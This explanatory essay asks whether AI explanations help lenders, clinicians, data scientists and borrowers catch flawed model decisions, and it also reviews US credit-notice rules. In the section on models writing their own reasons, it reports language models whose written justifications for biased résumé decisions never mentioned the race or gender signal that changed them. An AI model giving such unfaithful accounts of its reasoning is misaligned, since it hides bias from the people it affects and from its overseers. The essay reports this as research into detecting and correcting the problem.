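A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more a year. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed these explanations with European data protection law in mind, and stated that they describe the model's behavior, which need not match reality. Unlike SHAP values alone, they reveal something about the decision threshold, because they show applicants how far they were from approval. They don't show why the lender chose that threshold.

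US credit law requires lenders to state their specific reasons for refusing an applicant in an adverse action notice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that these "principal reasons" differ from counterfactual explanations. The official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who barely passed. This tends to pick out serious deficiencies, while a counterfactual picks out whatever is closest to being fixed. A counterfactual could therefore conceal that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, such as race, and leave them believing that the outcome was under their control.

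Finding the "smallest" change requires a common scale for things like income and time in a job, and software usually bases that scale on the spread of the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender on whose scale $5,000 of income equals a year of employment, and another on whose scale $10,000 does. If an applicant could qualify at either lender by earning $6,000 more or by staying in the job for another year, the first lender would advise staying in the job, because $6,000 counts as 1.2 years on its scale. The second would advise earning more, because $6,000 counts as only 0.6 years on its scale.

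The advice also assumes that people can change one input at a time. An applicant who follows advice to earn more by moving to a better-paid job resets their length of employment, and the lender may refuse them again. They would have no reason to expect this if the notice left out length of employment. Advice can also conflict with a person's other needs, as when someone told to stay in their job needs a new one for its health insurance.

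A lender may also retrain its model before the applicant has finished following the advice. Some models favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so an applicant told to stay longer in a job can stay too long. An applicant who wants a cheap loan may follow an explanation of how to get approved and be offered one with a high interest rate.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that these explanations give lenders a new kind of power. Each explanation requires choosing which factors to mention and which interest rate to aim for, and a lender could make both choices to increase its profits. Disclosing many more alternatives would reduce that power but could eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret.

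### How well do the tools explain credit refusals?

The most direct evidence on credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study from FinRegLab and Stanford. The study used 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would have rejected because it estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four factors behind every rejection, and the researchers did the same with four versions of free software.

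With real credit data, the correct explanation for a decision isn't known, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four factors. If those factors explain the rejection, the model should reject the matching applicants too. In the second, they changed the four factors, where possible in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model would approve them. The simple model in the table is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The complex models have hundreds of inputs.

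| How the tool chose four factors | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Applicants approved after changes, complex models | Look-alikes approved, simple model | Applicants approved after changes, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful factors | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool scores low on the first test and high on the second. On complex models, SHAP did comparatively well, while LIME was hardly better than picking factors at random. Small design choices also affected the results. Some tools ranked factors by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which can include factors that helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the model approved 24% of the look-alikes.

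The two tests disagree on the simple model, where SHAP scores better on look-alikes and LIME scores better on changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this kind of disagreement and applies it to adverse action notices. The conflict matters legally because, under the official guidance, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually scored. A lender could cite one test as evidence that its reasons are accurate, while a critic could cite the other to dispute them.

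Good tools also give different results from each other. For the complex models, any two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four factors for the same applicant and model. Some of the differences are in detail, since one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. Grouping the factors by type raised the overlap to about 2.3. An applicant might still get a noticeably different letter depending on which software the lender had bought.

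Companies found it harder to produce advice on how to qualify than reasons for rejection. Blattner, Stark and colleagues asked them to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the simple logistic model, the companies suggested an average of 8 changes, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the most complex model, a neural network, they suggested an average of 137 changes, which worked for only 27%. Many of the changes were larger than any in the data. About a third of applicants would have received advice that had nothing in common with the reasons for their rejection, which supports Barocas and colleagues' distinction between advice and reasons.

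These tests compare tools with one another, so they can't establish that SHAP found the true causes of any rejection. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so the study did not cover the plain-language reasons that applicants would read. More importantly for misspecified objectives, neither test checks whether the model's decision was right, so a tool could score perfectly for explaining a model that rejects the wrong people.

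The same project also examined whether explanations help to correct a model. Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce gaps between groups by finding the inputs that contribute most to the gap and removing them. FinRegLab reports that this made the models less accurate and did little or nothing for fairness. Automated searches for alternative models did much better. One of them, joint optimisation, trains a model to reduce group differences and prediction errors together. It changes the objective directly and doesn't require an explanation of the old model.

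### Heat maps on medical images

The usual explanation for images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A map can show that a model responds to the corner of an X-ray, but someone still has to work out what in that corner affects the output and whether it should.

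In an early test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and others replaced a trained network's internal settings with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some explanation methods still produced much the same map, so those maps probably showed the outlines in the picture more than anything about the model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray models estimated the age of a child's bones. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag on every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, and models trained on these images learned to use the tag. In other versions, the misleading cue was a striped pattern or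 a blurred background.

The researchers compared maps on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. When they already knew about the tag and checked hand X-rays that had it, the defective model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from a sound model that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so a reader could easily have mistaken a sound model for a defective one. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. A reader who didn't suspect the tag might check only images without it, where the map has no tag to mark.

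Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who saw no explanation gave the defective model a median rating of 4. Those who saw an explanation but had no warning of the flaw gave it a 3, so the explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. The only group to give it a 2 knew about the possible flaw and had a method that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance.

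This fits the theory of the targeted explainer, which works best for a regulator who already knows what to look for. It also weakens Doshi-Velez and Kim's hope that explanations will reveal unknown problems, at least for images. The question remained open after 2022. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure whether explanation methods reveal unknown flaws and argued that some methods may.

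### Models that write their own reasons

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can screen résumés and write out their reasoning before they decide. Anyone can read this reasoning, whereas a list of weights is harder to understand. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the reasoning reports what affects the decision. They took real résumés, changed the names to suggest the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender, and asked several models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model to avoid bias.

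In a simple test without realistic details, the models treated Black and white candidates, and women and men, almost equally. The researchers then added details such as a description of the company from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Where the gaps were statistically significant, keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications.

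Some earlier work had suggested that models trained to reason produce more faithful explanations of their decisions, so Karvonen and Marks looked closely at one such model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They found 63 résumés for which changing only the demographic signal changed the decision. They found no acknowledgement of this in the written reasoning for any of the 63.

Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decisions. When the prompt included a description of Meta, three leading models had racial gaps of 6% to 9% if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. These models are now old, and newer ones may explain their decisions more accurately. But an employer who read every justification in the study would have found nothing wrong, while a disparity test on matched résumés revealed the bias straight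 away.

Access to the models' internals did help to remove it. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about Black and white people, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. They then adjusted each activation *v* while the model was running:

*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*,

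where *u* is the direction for race or gender, *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, and the sum covers both directions. After the change, every candidate sits at the midpoint on race and gender as far as these directions capture them.

The adjustment cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names from résumés would not have hidden. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to openly available models. An employer who buys screening from a vendor would normally have to rely on the vendor to apply it. Someone also had to identify race and gender as the problem in advance, and a test of outcomes was needed to confirm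 that the repair had worked.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing black boxes with interpretable models, which would avoid most of these difficulties. In Slack and colleagues' summary, Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model and that they present correlations, not the original computation. With an interpretable model, the computation itself serves as the explanation. If a credit score is a sum of points for each answer, a refused applicant can add up the points, and the lender has no separate explanation to manipulate.

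The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Rudin denies that they must, and whether they do probably varies from case to case. In Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's credit experiment, the lender's simple model had a squared error about 18% higher than the complex one. But that model could use only five variables, a much tighter limit than readability requires. The logistic regression in the FinRegLab study had more than forty. Lenders can also restrict a complex model so that, for example, more late payments never reduce the predicted risk. This keeps applicants from raising their predicted risk by going further than a lender advises, though it doesn't make the whole model readable.

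These comparisons measure accuracy against the recorded label. If the label is a poor proxy, some of the accuracy an interpretable model gives up may be accuracy at predicting the wrong thing. But a simple model could also lose the information needed to predict the outcome people care about. Squared error can't distinguish the two cases, so anyone weighing Rudin's proposal against a complex model needs some measure of that outcome.

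## Do people given explanations notice when a model is wrong?

An accurate explanation helps correct a bad decision only if someone, such as a doctor or a rejected loan applicant, reads it, sees that something is wrong and overrules or challenges the model. Researchers test whether people do this by showing them a model's advice with and without an explanation. Their main worry is over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

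Average accuracy is a poor guide to over-reliance, because an explanation can raise a person's accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person follows its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The person will get 62 answers right, 6 of them by rejecting bad advice. If an explanation makes them follow the model 80% of the time instead, they will get 68 right but reject only 4 of the 20 wrong answers. The most useful results are therefore those for cases where the model was wrong.

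### A pricing formula that anyone could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Some could read the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. All groups saw the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

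People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though its estimates were more accurate than theirs.

The researchers then added a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced this apartment about $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. People who could read the formula had enough information to see why the price was too high, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant, and it appeared again in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

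The likely cause is information overload, since people busy with the formula may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and the formula no longer made a significant difference among them.

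Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that real systems could automatically warn users about unusual cases. Such warnings might prevent errors like the three-bathroom one, but they would do little about a misspecified objective, which can affect ordinary cases.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not the model is right

The pricing model was more accurate than the people using it, so they could improve just by deferring to it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model was also more accurate than the people in earlier studies where explanations had raised accuracy, including one on loan defaults. In each case the model would have done better alone than with a person involved.

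For a fairer test, they recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw explanations, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

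On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people with explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

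Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they used the AI. In the answers they analysed, 29 people said the highlighted words helped them read faster, and only 17 said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. When the AI was unsure, the researchers tried also explaining its second most likely answer. This made people less likely to follow the AI in those cases but didn't significantly raise their accuracy, since someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

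*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations in ordinary language. People given explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. A combined measure called "appropriate reliance" still rose, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

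Explanations from language models have much the same effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. When the explanation for a wrong answer is coherent, readers have no contradiction to alert them to the error.

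### Clinicians and a model trained to predict age

In the best-known medical trial, published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that they worked in 13 US states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

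Two of the cases came without AI advice, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. Six others came with predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, a clear case of a misspecified objective. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and marked areas outside the lungs. Another biased model predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat.

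| Advice the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | about 64% | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model's advice, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who had both the advice and a heat map showing the model's fault still did about 9 points worse than they had with no AI.

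If the figures are right, explanations still have some value. Advice with explanations would do more good than harm if less than about a third of it came from the biased models, compared with about a fifth for advice without explanations. But these limits depend partly on the 2.3 points, which may be due to chance.

Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. When an explanation highlights a bone, the clinician has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age alone is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. US guidance on medical software nevertheless relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. The trial was somewhat artificial, because the clinicians worked from case descriptions and saw only three biased predictions each, which gave them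 little opportunity to notice a pattern.

### Trials in which explanations helped

Some medical trials are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma first with an AI's predictions alone and then with explanations too. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless cases correctly cleared, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, although accuracy rose for only 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

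A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a trial with a similar design and a weaker result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured how much people trusted or understood an explanation, which is weak evidence of whether they would overrule a bad one.

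A trial must also include some bad advice to detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but tested only cases where the AI was correct, so following it was always the right choice. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice is a different matter.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* provides the most direct evidence in favour of explanations. It tested people without medical training. In some tasks where both the participants' first answer and the AI's answer were wrong, participants' judgements shifted towards the correct answer after they saw the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations led people to reflect on their own decisions. So over-reliance is not inevitable, and an explanation can sometimes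 help a reader question the model's conclusion.

Pooled results suggest that such benefits are not typical. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined many experiments on classification tasks. People did better with AI support that included explanations, but Haag found that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference. The measured effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias, which is a reason to be careful with the positive trials.

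Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, but explanations still did not significantly improve on the confidence score. Such feedback might have been expected to teach people to read explanations more critically, because seeing a convincing explanation followed by a bad result is a reason to be more suspicious next time.

Feedback is also harder to get outside an experiment. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a hospital's model predicts spending when it should predict medical need, showing staff what each patient went on to cost would only increase their trust in the model.

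### Do data scientists read explanations more critically?

The people who build models have more time and training than a doctor on a ward, and they can change the model if they find a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a tool that displayed an interpretable model as a set of charts, one for each feature. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

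The researchers tested for six common problems, several of which they had planted in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

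Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the charts showed. But they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds gave it a favourable rating.

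Some of the suspicions that people did voice were very relevant. One participant, seeing that marital status was the strongest predictor of income, asked, "Should we approve loans to married people and not single people". Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped explanations would prompt this kind of response.

The first study had no group working without a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or harmed. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In an experiment with 119 practitioners, those who used charts from an interpretability tool spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without one, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Tools with interactive features took more effort to use and did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute the problem to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems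 good enough, in this case because a chart quickly provides a plausible story and people stop looking.

### Can borrowers tell when a refusal is wrong?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 British adults. Participants imagined themselves as five applicants in turn and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

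Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm used false data that listed a debt collection account the applicant didn't have. In the second, it refused an applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. In the third, it left out relevant facts, such as an income of £280,000.

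Every participant received some explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used the data. The others listed only the facts the algorithm considered and how important each was. The table shows the share of participants who correctly challenged each refusal.

| Explanation | False data | Relied on one fact | Left out relevant facts |
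|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Facts considered and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| The same, with averages and data sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same again, with the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Nearly everyone spotted the false data. This supports one traditional purpose of credit notices, which is to help people correct their files. But participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at challenging its flawed reasoning, and those who saw the exact rule did worst. They were no more reluctant than the others to challenge decisions in general, since all the groups judged the two correct decisions about equally well.

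The extra detail did help people understand the algorithm in one respect. About 84% of those who received it could name the most important factor, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. They were also more likely to say they had enough information and felt confident challenging a wrong decision. A lender or regulator who selected explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

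Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. They did not design the experiment to test this, but it fits the result for the exact rule. It is also a problem for Rudin's case for interpretable models, because a borrower who can add up every point in a credit score may be satisfied that the lender added correctly and not ask whether the scoring rule is a good one.

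Every group received an explanation, so the trial can't show whether explanations are better than nothing. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own simplified prediction of who would miss payments, but a sensible person might accept a rule that turns away anyone with debts in collection. Participants were also paid to look for errors in an imaginary application. Real applicants may not read the letter, although they know their own finances better and have more reason to care about the result.

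### One wrong decision or a wrong objective

In most of these experiments, the correct answer was the same quantity that the model had learned to predict. The apartment model and the participants both predicted sale prices, so participants could correct the model's errors without asking whether price was the right thing to predict. A person who looks only for bad predictions may find nothing wrong with a model that has a misspecified objective.

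Very few experiments test whether explanations help people notice a wrong objective. Few papers on explanation methods involve people at all. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. None of the experiments described here involved recruiters judging job applicants, so the results apply to hiring only by analogy.

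Jabbour's trial comes closest, because the label behind the pneumonia predictions was wrong. But the clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time. A doctor who noticed the highlighted bones and rejected pneumonia for an 82-year-old would have corrected one diagnosis, while the model kept making the same prediction for other elderly patients. To fix the model, the doctor would have had to realise that it was responding to age in general, report this, and persuade someone to retrain or withdraw it.

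Asking people directly about a model's purpose may work better than showing them how it weighs the facts. One of the six problems in Kaur and colleagues' first study was that the census data were decades old, and the researchers asked the 11 data scientists whether the model would still work on current data. Ten recognised the problem, more than recognised any of the others. The question nearly gave away the answer, and the sample was tiny, but a reviewer could ask the same kind of question about a model's label or the relative seriousness of its errors.

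People who look for faults in a whole model do sometimes find them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their own model's formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and chose the odd apartments to exploit this. Their participants had the same formula and mostly missed the problem, but they were pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model.

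Researchers could test this directly by asking people who buy or approve models to choose between two, such as one that predicts medical need and one that predicts spending. One group would see only each model's accuracy, a second would also see explanations, and a third would read a plain statement of what each model predicts.

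## Did the duty to explain credit refusals reach the lenders' objectives?

US lenders have had to explain refusals since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. European applicants have been able to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for explanations since 2018. US and European regulators and courts have acted against companies that gave no reasons, vague reasons or false ones. In the cases that follow, they ordered payments and better explanations, but none ordered a lender to change what its model predicts.

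### What a US lender has to send

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took it over from the Federal Reserve in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of having all the information it normally considers. If it refuses, the adverse action notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

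The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, without leaving out a principal one. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

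A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a lender that used a credit report to disclose this, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score (or five, if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries). These factors explain the credit bureau's score and do not count as reasons for the lender's own decision, so an applicant may get two different lists. The FCRA also gives the applicant a free copy of the report and a right to dispute errors in it.

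Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a space for other reasons. Most of the items describe the applicant's circumstances. The forms have no field for the outcome the lender tried to predict or the cut-off it used.

### From a score to a letter

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor *i*, *a*ᵢ, with the average points of a comparison group, *m*ᵢ, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls, *m*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ. The comparison group is either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

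Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's pass mark is 195 points and an applicant scores 143.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 22 |
| Share of credit limit used | 25 | 38 | 13 | 43 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 26 | 16 | 23 | 13 |
| Age of automobile | 8 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
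| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 19 | 4 | 26 | 11 |
| Income | 45 | 44 | −1 | 52 | 7 |
| Total | 143 | 197 | 54 | 222 | 79 |

If the lender compares her with applicants who barely passed, the letter will list length of residence, share of credit limit used, age of automobile and late payments. If it compares her with all applicants, late payments will come first, and recent inquiries will replace age of automobile. The CFPB accepts both methods of comparison.

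Neither letter would help her question the lender's objective. If the lender had set the pass mark at 150, she would still have failed, and under the second method she would have received the same letter, because the averages for all applicants don't depend on the pass mark. At 140 she would have got the loan. The right pass mark depends on how much worse a bad loan is than a lost customer, and the lender can weigh the two however it likes without changing the letters it sends to people who fail either way.

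The label is also hidden. The lender may have trained its scorecard to predict any payment 30 days late, even though many people who pay a month late soon catch up and cost it very little. A scorecard trained on actual losses might give more weight to income, and she might pass. But the lender calculates its reasons from the points the first scorecard assigned, so the reasons leave out the effect of choosing that label.

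The age of the car is the most promising item for someone looking for a fault, because she might reasonably wonder what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB uses this example, and it requires the lender to disclose such a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain the connection to someone who finds the factor odd, as the physicians did with the asthma rule.

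### Two circulars on complex algorithms

As lenders adopted machine learning, some could no longer easily work out their reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the duty to explain refusals applies whatever technology a lender uses. A lender can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model, and it may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB warned may not be possible with less interpretable models.

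Read strictly, the duty to explain refusals could have forced some lenders to change their models. But a lender could comply by replacing a neural network with a simple scorecard trained on the same label, which would make the model easier to explain without changing its objective.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed vague wording, stating that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it is inaccurate. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes the profession matters because it affects income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

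In another footnote, the CFPB said that using such factors might be unlawful discrimination, but that the circular did not address whether any factor was lawful. A lender that honestly wrote "profession" would meet the notice requirement, whether or not it should have been scoring people by profession.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave general reasons in its Federal Register (2025) notice: it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think companies' reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. It said the withdrawal might not be final. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit group, notes in NCLC (2025) that the CFPB criticised none of the documents individually and left the statute, Regulation B and the official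 interpretation unchanged.

Lenders must still send specific reasons that match the factors they scored, and the regulation contains no exception for machine learning. The 2022 circular mostly quoted rules that remain in force. Lenders no longer have the worked examples about professions and shopping, and they have less reason to fear enforcement because the CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no replacement for that guidance. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) summarises the three changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026, and none of them concerns notices.

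### What US authorities ordered

Defective notices were among the violations that Federal Reserve examiners cited most often in 2023, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2023*. The CFPB also checked notices across several markets that year, according to its report in the Federal Register (2024). Examiners keep most of their dealings with individual banks confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what a bank had to change. One exception is a set of findings from early 2025 in which examiners told car lenders to test and validate how they select reasons, according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights*. Such testing would make the letters more accurate without testing the lending decisions themselves.

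In 2015 the phone company Sprint paid $2.95 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had sent late or incomplete notices to customers who were charged an extra $7.99 a month because of poor credit. Sprint also had to send proper notices on time and correct the incomplete ones it had already sent. The FTC did not challenge how Sprint decided who should pay the fee. In 2013 Time Warner Cable had paid $1.9 million for failing to send notices to customers who had to pay deposits because of their credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act required these notices for worse terms rather than refusals, but their purpose is similar to that of refusal notices.

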